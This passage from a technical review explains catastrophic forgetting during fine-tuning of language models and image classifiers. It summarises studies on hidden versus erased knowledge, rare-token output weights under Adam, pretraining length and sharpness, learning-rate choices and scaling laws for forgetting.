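The dot over h_a stands for its rate of change, and δ̄_B is the average error on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact a, so all the old hidden states move at the same speed and in the same direction. Palit and colleagues call this the common shift.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. Raising the first favours the half of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, and the second distinguishes answers within a half. Two new facts have errors of (−1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). Correcting either one requires a higher first coordinate, but their second coordinates cancel, so the average error is (−1, 0). With α = 0.5, every old hidden state moves at a rate of (0.5, 0). The old facts drift towards the new answers, but the coordinate that distinguishes them from one another does not change. This common shift works like b in the toy model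 of capitals, which lowered every country's margin at once but left the link from England to London intact.

The errors push in the same direction only if the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its guesses about unfamiliar people over both halves of the vocabulary, so if all the right answers lie in one half, every error pushes the model towards that half. Most of the pushes cancel if the right answers are spread over both halves. In the small memory, spreading the new answers over the whole vocabulary made the push towards B's half about ten times weaker, and the collapse disappeared.

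The common shift also happens before the model can learn the new facts individually. Each new fact's own error has weight 1/n in the average over n new facts, while the part common to all the errors reaches every hidden state with weight α. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the common part has 64 times the weight of a single fact's own error.

### Why the same training brings the facts back

Shared keys and concentrated answers are enough to cause a collapse, but recovery also requires the normalization layer found in every transformer block. This layer fixes the length of each hidden state, so a larger common shift shrinks the part that is specific to the fact. For example, if the specific part has length 1 and a perpendicular shift has length 2, their sum has length √5, and rescaling leaves the specific part only 0.45 times as large as it would be without the shift.

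Early in fine-tuning this helps the model with the new facts, because their specific parts still point confidently to wrong answers. Later, when the specific parts point to the right answers, a large shift gets in their way, and gradient descent reduces it. In a simplified form of the equation that Palit and colleagues derive, the length s of the shift grows or shrinks with the sign of

σ × γ_shared − s × γ_individual

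Here σ is the length of the specific parts. The two γ terms measure how much the shared direction and the specific parts favour the right answers over the model's current predictions. The shared term soon falls to about zero because the shared direction can distinguish the right half of the answers but not the right answer within it. With σ = 1 and s = 2, a γ_individual of −0.5 gives +1, so the shift grows, while a γ_individual of +0.5 gives −1, so it shrinks. Old and new facts share the shift, so when training reduces it for the new facts, the old ones become readable again. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalization layer, recall collapsed and never recovered.

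Erosion comes instead from the small random overlaps between individual keys, which the derivation ignored. These overlaps shift the output for each old fact towards the answers of new facts with similar keys. When the small memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as that of a random new fact. These shifts accumulate, and no term in the equations counteracts them.

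Palit and colleagues separated hiding from erosion by intervening in the small memory. When recall of the old facts was at its lowest, 17%, deleting only the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction μ raised it to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same deletion raised recall from 55% to only 91%, with the remaining 9% lost to erosion. Removing the shared part at every step of training prevented the collapse completely but didn't protect the old facts in the long run. After 5,000 steps, recall was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training.

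The transformers behaved similarly. In the one with feed-forward parts, subtracting the average change in the scores of A's facts raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. The timing of the lowest point also depended on how many of the new facts the model had learned, not on the number of steps. Across different learning rates and batch sizes, the attention-only model reached it between step 34 and step 100, but had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With only 125 new people instead of 500, the collapse was shallower and ended only after the model had learned 89% of the new facts.

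### Removing one direction from OLMo 2 1B

A pretrained language model is a harder test because nobody has arranged its answers into two neat halves. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, and tracked 422 facts about real people, companies and places. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 87% of them correctly. None of the new answers taught in fine-tuning began with the same token as any of the tracked answers.

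In one run, the new facts were arbitrary. The researchers invented people and randomly assigned them real employers, cities, countries and languages. In another, the new facts were true and concerned the makers of little-known products. A product's name often hints at its maker, since a car model suggests a carmaker. The theory predicts that the old facts will recover only if the new ones are arbitrary. If many new facts share hints that keep improving the model's predictions, training does not push the model to reverse the shift.

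Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, then collapsed. It rose because text full of factual statements made the model more likely to answer at all. The table shows recall at steps 80 and 400, with and without a weight edit that Palit and colleagues made to test their explanation.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
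|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Arbitrary | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Some of the old knowledge came back in the run with arbitrary facts, but in the run with real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The edit subtracts the largest direction from the change in each of 112 weight tables. That direction makes up about 15% of a typical change, measured by squared size. The edit restored most of the lost recall in both runs, so even the steady decline with real products was mostly a loss of access to knowledge the model still had.

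The edit also damages the new facts, so it might just return the model to an earlier stage of training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing models that recalled equally many new facts. When the edited model recalled 34% of the facts about products, it recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for the ordinary model at the matching point. No stage of ordinary training gave that combination. This is better evidence than their other control, in which removing a random direction of the same size didn't change recall. A random direction in such a large table hardly affects any input the model receives, so removing one would probably have had no effect, whatever caused the collapse.

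Recovery in OLMo was also modest, from 28% to 38%, and Palit and colleagues expect it to be weaker on ordinary data. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways besides how predictable their answers are. The evidence is therefore stronger that the collapse happens and that the edit fixes it than it is for the conditions under which recovery happens spontaneously.

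### Fast suppression and slow noise

Fine-tuning can also narrow what a model does without teaching it anything new, for example by showing it only one style of writing. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting*, Luo and colleagues (a different group from the one that found heavy forgetting in BLOOMZ) studied this with an artificial grammar. The grammar builds 16-token sequences from a four-level tree in which every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They pretrained transformers with about 12.6 million weights on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six expansions. The other three were absent from this text but were never penalised.

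The missing expansions' share of the output soon fell from half to almost zero. The lowest level of the tree changed first and the top level last, consistent with a predicted delay that grows by a factor of √3 per level. But the models could still interpret the missing expansions when they appeared in the context. When Luo and colleagues replaced an expansion there with one of its missing synonyms, the models' internal state hardly changed, and their next-token predictions stayed close to optimal. This ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

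Given the first half of a sequence that contained missing expansions, the models still wrote the second half almost entirely with the expansions they had kept. So a prompt full of the old material can fail to bring out a behaviour even when the representations that support it are intact, which is another reason not to treat failed prompts as proof of erasure.

The explanation for the two speeds lies in how small steps add up. Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, an update rule that divides each gradient by its own recent size, so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however small the gradient is. If the steps keep the same sign, a weight travels η × t in t steps. If their signs are random, most of the movement cancels and the weight typically ends up about η × √t from its starting point. The time it takes to travel a distance D is therefore

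- D/η under a steady push
- (D/η)² under random noise

Fine-tuning suppresses an expansion steadily, because every batch of text favours the others. After the expansion is suppressed, the weights still fluctuate from batch to batch, and Luo and colleagues propose that these fluctuations slowly scramble the representations that training no longer maintains.

Suppose D is 0.01 for both processes. At a learning rate of 0.0001, suppression takes 100 steps and erasure takes 10,000. At a third of that rate, suppression takes 300 steps and erasure takes 90,000, so the knowledge stays hidden but recoverable for longer, both in steps and relative to the time suppression takes. The model is also in better condition when suppression is complete, because random drift has moved the weights only 0.0006, compared with 0.0010 at the higher rate, despite three times as many steps. How low a developer can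 set the learning rate in practice depends on what the new task requires.

Luo and colleagues confirmed both rules with learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. Multiplying time by η made the curves for the models' output coincide, and multiplying it by η² did the same for the internal representations. They then changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very improbable. Suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed exactly as before, which rules out continued suppression as the cause of the decay.

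Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can make erasure happen sooner. With a decay coefficient λ, it pulls the weights towards zero over about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps for η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. If noise would take longer than that to erase the representations, the decay determines when they disappear. Pulling the weights towards the parent's values in the same way, instead of towards zero, delayed the loss of the representations and, when the pull was strong enough, prevented it for the whole run. Neither setting changed how fast the models stopped producing the missing expansions, because suppression needs only a small move away from the parent.

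When retrained on the full grammar between suppression and erasure, the models relearned the expansions at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. After erasure, they relearned the lower three levels more slowly than a new network. But relearning began to slow while a probe could still read the representations almost perfectly, because longer training had suppressed the missing expansions further and retraining had to undo that first. This complicates the savings argument, since slow relearning is not enough to show erasure. Luo and colleagues ran this test with only one seed.

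### A model that stops writing French

To see whether real language behaves similarly, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. Until about step 100, it still represented a coherent French sentence differently from the same words in scrambled order, but then the difference began to fade.

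Relearning followed the same timetable. The model recovered its French almost immediately when bilingual training resumed from step 100, but when training resumed from step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as it did for a model trained only on English. An experiment with English and Turkish, which have much less in common, gave similar results.

In this model the knowledge was hidden for only a short time. One hundred steps are about 3.3 million tokens of English and 1,000 steps are about 33 million, which is well within the range of ordinary fine-tuning. The model is tiny, though, and a larger one might keep its French for longer. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two published coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only one style of indentation or text formatting. They found the gap between fast and slow forgetting only "in limited cases". They tested the rules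 about learning rates only in the grammar. When they replaced old grammar rules with new ones instead of just withholding some, the models forgot and relearned in a different pattern.

The slow stages in the two studies probably also differ. In Palit and colleagues' small memory, each old fact drifts because of errors on particular new facts, so the drift fades as the model learns them. In Luo and colleagues' account, noise continues for as long as training does. Stopping training soon after the model has learned its new task would limit both effects.

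### Late layers change most in image classifiers

The first studies of where forgetting happens in a network used image classifiers. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained classifiers of three designs on five kinds of object and then on five others. They compared each layer's response to the same images before and after the second round of training. The responses changed a great deal in layers near the output but hardly at all in layers near the input.

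They backed this up with two interventions. Freezing the earliest layers during the second round had little effect on how well the network learned the new categories, so those layers didn't need to change. Resetting the latest layers to their old values afterwards, without changing the final classifier, restored much of the accuracy on the old categories, while resetting the earliest layers helped far less. Like other ways of undoing part of a weight change, resetting layers doesn't show that the changed layers still held the old knowledge.

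Ramasesh and colleagues also found that the network forgot most when the old and new tasks were moderately similar. Moderately similar images produce overlapping patterns inside the network but require conflicting answers, as the sums with ones and twos did. Very different images produce little overlap, and nearly identical ones have the same right answers.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, separated a network's final classifier from its features, the internal state just before the classifier. They call a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting. If a new linear probe trained on the features also does worse than before, they call it deep forgetting. They trained networks, some pretrained and some starting from random weights, on up to ten tasks in a row, and mixed a stored sample of earlier images into the later tasks (a form of replay).

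Storing a small sample was enough to prevent most deep forgetting, but the classifier needed a far larger one, and the gap closed only when the researchers stored nearly all the old images. This is because a few stored images, after long training, bunch tightly in feature space. Many boundaries separate these bunches perfectly, and the training loss does not favor the one that would also work for the thousands of old images that were not stored.

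In their theory, weight decay has two opposing effects on old features. When old classes no longer appear in training, their features survive only in directions the current classifier doesn't use, where weight decay multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at each step. With one of their settings, a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay λ of 0.0001, 37% would remain after 100,000 steps. But weight decay also stops the current classes' features from growing and swamping what is left of the old ones. The theory describes only the end state of very long training, not the early steps, when forgetting begins.

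Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay. That is encouraging for language models, but the small bilingual model lost its French features. One likely reason for the difference is that a network still uses the edges, textures and shapes it learned from old photographs when it trains on new ones, whereas training on English text does little to maintain what a model knows only about French.

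### The output weights of unused tokens

In place of a final classifier, a language model has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row and the final hidden state. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trace much of the forgetting in language models to the rows of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. They continued pretraining published models on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay, and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code.

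They froze one group of weights at a time during training and measured how much this reduced forgetting. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, most of them in rows for rarely used tokens, removed 31–51% of the forgetting in five models, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without freezing. Freezing an equal number of weights in the network's attention and feed-forward parts removed 0.4–12%. Freezing the matching weights in the input table, which turns tokens into the network's first internal state, made no difference.

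The mechanism begins with the gradient for the row of token t,

(p_t − 1) × h if t is the next token, and p_t × h if it isn't

where p_t is the probability the model gives to t and h is the final hidden state. An English word that never occurs in the Korean text only ever receives gradients of the p_t × h kind, which make it less probable. Each push is minute, since p_t is close to zero, but they all point roughly the same way. With plain gradient descent they would hardly matter. Adam, however, makes the steps about equally large for every weight. Its step is

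η × m / (√v + ε)

where m is the recent average of the gradient, √v is its recent typical size, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady at 10⁻⁷ and ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the step is 0.91η, almost the full learning rate. With ε at 10⁻⁴, it is 0.001η. A weight in the row of a common Korean token, with a steady gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁴, would still move by 0.67η.

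Han and colleagues therefore raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output table only. Across seven models with 0.4 to 12 billion weights, this removed 39–68% of the forgetting. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, loss rose by 0.202 instead of 0.629. Averaged over three runs, none of the seven models learned less Korean. Over six runs, however, Pythia-410M learned 7% less, and in two of those runs the change hardly reduced forgetting. An eighth model, the smallest, collapsed at its normal learning rate and benefited only at lower ones. Freezing the rows of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times worked about as well as raising ε, which supports the rare-token explanation.

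Training the output weights can also undo the protection that LoRA gives. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA and kept the output weights frozen, the loss on old text rose by 0.121. When they trained those weights as well, it rose by 2.82, or 23 times as much.

How much of this applies depends on the new text. When the researchers fine-tuned models on English instructions, whose vocabulary the models used all the time, raising ε in the output table reduced forgetting by only 6–15%. Freezing the feed-forward parts reduced it by 28–45%, but the models then learned up to 15% less, because changes to the same weights produced both the damage and the new skill.

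Han and colleagues propose predicting the risk of forgetting by counting how much of the old text consists of tokens that are rare in the new text. For Pythia-410M, the share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. But they used a higher learning rate for Korean, which inflates its result. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Korean trained at the learning rate used for code, forgetting rose by 0.137 for Korean and 0.181 for code, although the two measurements used different old text. The count is a rough guide at best, and the method applies only to optimizers like Adam that rescale each weight's gradient separately.

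### Do the output weights matter or not?

In Palit and colleagues' small memory, the output weights hardly mattered. The rows for A's answers changed by only 5% during the collapse and 10% by the end, and freezing the whole output table raised the recall that A recovered from just 56% to 61%. Han and colleagues removed a third of the forgetting or more by freezing part of the same table. Both groups also worked with OLMo 2 1B, in different ways:

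| | Palit and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New text | English sentences stating new facts | Korean text |
| Amount of text | About 13 million tokens by step 400 | 40 million tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Measure of forgetting | Recall of 422 facts | Loss on English text and code |
| Intervention | Undo one direction of each change outside the output table | Freeze or slow weights during training |

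The choice of optimizer can explain the result in the small memory. Palit and colleagues trained it with plain gradient descent, which barely changes a row whose gradient is tiny, so the effect that Han and colleagues describe could hardly arise there. This doesn't settle the question for OLMo, because both groups trained it with a version of Adam.

The higher learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference in OLMo, because when Han and colleagues repeated the experiment at 0.00001, the rate that Palit and colleagues used, raising ε still removed 44.5% of the forgetting. The way forgetting is measured could matter more. If the probability of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, recall doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511. However, Palit and colleagues also measured the loss on a sample of ordinary text, and their edit brought it close to its original value without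 changing the output table.

The findings about OLMo may not conflict. A token's score depends on both its output row and the hidden state, so damage to either can make a right answer wrong, and repairing either can make it right again. Suppose a fact has a margin of 4, the common shift lowers it by 3, and drift in the output rows lowers it by another 2, leaving a margin of −1 and a wrong answer. Without the shift the margin would be 2, and without the drift it would be 1. Either repair alone would fix the answer, so research groups testing different repairs would find different causes. Han and colleagues point out that shares of forgetting measured by freezing can add up to more than 100% for a similar reason.

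The kind of text probably affects the balance. Training on Korean pushes down nearly every English token in every sentence, whereas Palit and colleagues trained on English sentences whose new answers came from a small set, which produces a strong common shift. But sentences built from a few templates also leave most of the vocabulary unused, so by Han and colleagues' account the output table's rows for those unused tokens should have drifted too. Palit and colleagues didn't freeze the output table in OLMo. Repeating their runs with it frozen would show how much of the collapse comes from changes to the table.

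The studies also disagree about repairs after training. A common movement in the hidden states could be reversed afterwards, but one in the output rows had to be stopped during training. Han and colleagues found that the output rows of unused tokens had moved largely in one common direction, which accounted for 73% of the movement in OLMo by squared size. Subtracting that direction after training recovered less than 1% of the forgetting in OLMo and at most 4.6% in any model. Subtracting everything except that direction increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. They conclude that the smaller, row-specific changes had come to compensate for the common movement.

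## How the parent's pretraining and the learning rate affect forgetting

The same fine-tuning can cause much more forgetting in one parent than in another, even if both performed equally well on the old material beforehand. Part of the difference comes from how long each parent was pretrained relative to its size. The learning rate also matters, both during fine-tuning and towards the end of pretraining.

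### When a model runs out of room

A model's capacity is the amount of information its weights can hold. Recording which of 1,024 equally likely cities someone was born in takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers identify the city. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) cites estimates that transformers can store 2–4 bits per weight. A model with six million weights could then hold 12–24 million bits, or at most 2.4 million birthplaces, and it also needs room for grammar and everything else. Once the weights are full, the model can learn a thousand new birthplaces only by overwriting 10,000 bits of old knowledge.

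Marek and colleagues pretrained two models of this size, one on 20 tokens per weight (about 120 million tokens) and the other on 17,000 per weight (100 billion). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty for changing the parent's predictions on text the parent had generated. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. The strength of the penalty determined how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish.

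The penalty matters because ordinary training can destroy old knowledge even when a network has capacity to spare, as it did in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. The small language model, by contrast, lacked the capacity for both languages. When Marek and colleagues trained such a model on English and Spanish together until it stopped improving, no mixture of the two gave a low loss on both.

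They also fine-tuned a range of models until each reached a set loss on Spanish or had made 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, small models and those with very long pretraining never reached it. When Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same loss on English, the larger ones forgot less, as we would expect if the larger models held about as much knowledge in more space.

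This evidence is indirect because Marek and colleagues inferred how full the models were from their size and pretraining loss. Nearly all the models also had 46 million weights or fewer. The seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 had about 850 tokens of pretraining per weight, far fewer than 17,000. But Qwen3-0.6B, the model from which Hintze's parent was built, had about 60,000.

### Longer pretraining can produce a worse child

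Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion until they fine-tuned both to follow instructions. It then did 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of following instructions and 2% worse on science questions, about the same as a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in a seven-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model had only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller one.

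The saved versions also differed in their last learning rate, because the rate fell throughout pretraining. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models and lowered the rate to zero by the end of each run. These models had 15 to 90 million weights and were trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, the extra damage outweighed the improvement from the extra text.

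Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best rate for each new task only sometimes helped. In four of six tasks, very long pretraining still left the fine-tuned model worse at predicting ordinary web text.

Springer and colleagues explain this growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network that learns the components of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. It also gives noise one more thing to damage. If each layer is a table with d rows and columns, and the noise has standard deviation γ, the net change in the expected loss in the simplest case is

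(2dγ² − σ) × σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Under this noise, learning a component of strength 1 still lowers the loss by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. In this account, late pretraining adds weak components that are useful only while the weights stay undisturbed.

### Too little room or too much sensitivity?

Noise contains nothing to learn, so a lack of room for new information can't directly explain why noise does more damage after longer pretraining. But the two explanations overlap, because a model with less room left may also be more sensitive. A weight that stores more information probably has to be set more precisely, so the same change to it destroys more.

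The explanations differ on whether better training could prevent forgetting. If the parent has no spare capacity, no method can add unrelated information without losing some of the old. If it is only sensitive to weight changes, smaller steps or a penalty on changed predictions should help. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a heavily pretrained parent with very small steps and a strong penalty until it does as well on the new task as a parent with less pretraining. If forgetting persists whatever the method, that suggests the parent lacks spare capacity.

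The six-million-weight model with 17,000 tokens per weight failed this kind of test, so capacity was probably its limit. Springer and colleagues' OLMo-1B results come from ordinary fine-tuning, so either limited capacity or sensitivity could explain them. Varying how much the model has to learn would also help separate the two causes. If capacity is the limit, learning a thousand arbitrary birthplaces should displace more old knowledge than learning one simple answer format from a thousand examples. If sensitivity is the cause, both should do similar damage when the weight changes are similar in size and direction.

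Even in the smallest models, forgetting must depend on more than capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with six million weights at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The models pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less. Since all the models had the same size and the same English loss before fine-tuning, they presumably had about the same spare capacity.

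### Sharpness at the end of pretraining

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the sensitivity to the way pretraining ends. Their explanation depends on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Suppose the loss along that direction is ½sw², where s is the sharpness and w is the distance from the minimum. One gradient step changes w to

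(1 − ηs) × w

Plain gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle where the sharpness s is above 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started. In practice, sharpness tends to rise to about that limit and hover there. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit. At a tenth of the rate, the model can settle somewhere ten times as sharp, where a later change to the weights does more damage.

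Computing the sharpness of a large model is impractical, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. They tracked five models through pretraining. For two of them, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of SmolLM3 for 500 steps each, forgetting also jumped at that point in pretraining.

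The sudden jump suggests that the number of tokens isn't the only cause, since that number grows steadily. Capacity could still be a cause, because lowering the learning rate also improves a model's predictions, and the model may store more information as the rate falls.

Rofin and colleagues tried to test the cause directly but did not succeed. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, keeping the learning rate constant in one run and lowering it to zero over the second half of another. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training text affected the result. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* provides better support, reporting that models do better after fine-tuning if their pretraining rate never falls.

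The final learning rate can't explain everything either, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and those with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. But the longer runs also included more steps at low learning rates, so a version of the sharpness explanation could still be right.

### What a lower fine-tuning rate preserves

A low learning rate at the end of pretraining seems to make a parent more fragile, but a low rate during fine-tuning protects it. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, on conversations at several constant learning rates. When compared at equal loss on the new training data, the children trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal states had moved further from the parent's.

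A simplified version of their explanation uses a single step of length a. Suppose it moves the model's internal features by a, and lowers the new loss by a − ½sa², where s is the curvature along the step. The movement per unit of progress is then

1 / (1 − ½sa)

When the parent's sharpness s is 1, a learning rate a of 0.2 moves the features by 1.11 for each unit of progress, and a learning rate of 1 moves them by 2. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss as a few large ones while changing the features less. Doubling s has the same effect as doubling a, so a sharper parent behaves as if the learning rate were higher.

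Equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on new questions. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy instead of loss. They fine-tuned models on medical calculations and on matching shop searches to products, then tested them on mathematics, programming and following instructions. A learning rate of 0.000001 usually preserved much more general ability than higher rates, with similar accuracy on the new task. They argue that many reports of severe damage result from learning rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) later found that supervised fine-tuning lowered general scores by 33.2 percentage points on average.

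Lin and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, an upper limit on how much the loss on old text can rise:

rise in old loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Δ is the required improvement on the new text, λ is the step size, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. With invented values of k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and Δ = 1, reducing λ from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the limit from 0.3 to 0.15, but no step size can bring it below 0.1. This agrees with their experiments, in which a low learning rate didn't always remove the damage and sometimes reduced accuracy on the new task.

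The highest safe learning rate also depends on the training text. In a second result, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per example to which the parent assigns very low probability. Cutting that number from 100 to 4 would allow a rate five times as high. In the shopping task, a rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001 when the answers contained only a label, but not when they included the reasoning.

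Marek and colleagues found that halving an already low learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss, with no further reduction in forgetting. They could avoid the extra steps by mixing in old text, which allowed a high rate with little forgetting.

### Adjusting the rate to the loss

A low learning rate works less well when the new material is unfamiliar. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and measured the average change on four general tests. Their method, FINCH, lowers the rate only while the loss is high.

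| Training | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 points | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| SFT at a low rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

The low learning rate prevented most of the damage, but the models gained only about half as much on the new facts. More training steps might have narrowed that gap.

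FINCH follows from a limit on how much one step can raise the old loss. The main term in that limit is proportional to η√L, where L is the current loss on the new text, because a high loss allows a large gradient. Keeping this term constant requires

η = κ / √L

where κ is a constant that developers choose. At a loss of 4, the rate is half what it is at a loss of 1, and at a loss of 0.25 it is twice as high. In practice, Prashant and colleagues use a running average of the loss and cap the rate at 0.00005. The schedule is most cautious early in fine-tuning, which is also when Rofin and colleagues saw internal states move fastest.

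The proof applies to plain gradient descent, but the experiments used a version of Adam, where a high loss doesn't necessarily produce a large step. The case for FINCH therefore depends more on its results than on the proof.

Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH causes 93% less forgetting than standard SFT across two models and three tasks, with the sum of the average losses falling from 61.9 points to 3.9. The improvement is large, but gains on some tests cancel losses on others in these sums, so 93% is not the share of lost answers that FINCH saved. For example, Llama's loss of 1.2 points in the table combines drops of 4.2 points on a common-sense test and 2.6 on general knowledge with a gain of 2.2 on another common-sense test.

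### Scaling laws for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a result from quantities such as model size and the amount of data. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fitted one for a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model trained with LoRA. The measure of forgetting was how poorly the child predicted the parent's own choices of next token on Wikipedia text. On instruction data, the fit was

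forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × loss on the new data

Each reduction of 0.1 in the loss on the new task therefore added about 0.17 to forgetting. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights avoids forgetting at a given performance on the new task. But the fitted runs varied the LoRA rank and the number of steps, while Rofin and colleagues found that the learning rate changes forgetting even when the loss on the new task is the same.

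Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, covered more sizes and kinds of text. They fine-tuned five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, stopping each run where the loss on unseen new text was lowest. They predict the loss on pretraining text as

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

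N is the number of weights, D is the number of different tokens in the new text, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into fine-tuning. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text.

For computer code from GitHub, A = 85, B = 1,512, α = 0.61, β = 0.33 and E = 0.05. Suppose we fine-tune the 334-million-weight model on 30 million tokens of code, with no pretraining text mixed in. D^β is about 293 and N^α is about 158,000, so the middle term is 85 × 293 / 158,000, or 0.16. Adding E gives a rise in loss of 0.21. The table repeats the calculation for two other kinds of text and for a mixture with 1% pretraining text. The published constants are rounded, so the results are approximate.

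| New text | Rise in old loss, no pretraining text | Rise in old loss, 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GitHub code | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Larger models also forget less. For fine-tuning on code without pretraining text, the predicted rise is 0.62 in the smallest model and 0.12 in the largest. This agrees with Harmon and colleagues' finding that larger models usually lost fewer answers.

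The constant E is about 0.05 for every kind of text, and it remains even when the model is fine-tuned only on pretraining text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. They fine-tuned at a constant rate about three times the final pretraining rate, which undid some of the benefit of lowering the rate during pretraining. If they are right, conflicting facts and a lack of room don't cause this part of the damage.

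The formula predicts the total loss with an average error of 0.49%. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only to smaller models and datasets, the error on larger ones was 0.83%. These percentages are relative to the total loss, so the forecasts of forgetting are less precise than they look. If the total loss is 3, an error of 0.83% is 0.025, about a fifth of the forgetting of 0.12 predicted for the largest model on code.

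The law also has no term for the length of pretraining or the learning rate. All five parents were pretrained on 100 tokens per weight, and the main runs used one rule for setting the fine-tuning learning rate. A developer can't use the fitted constants to predict how much a parent pretrained on thousands of tokens per weight will forget.

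## Supervised training, reinforcement learning and distance from the parent

Forgetting also depends on whether the training answers come from outside, as in SFT, or from the model itself, as in RL. Several research groups have found that RL damages old abilities less than SFT does, but they disagree about the reason.

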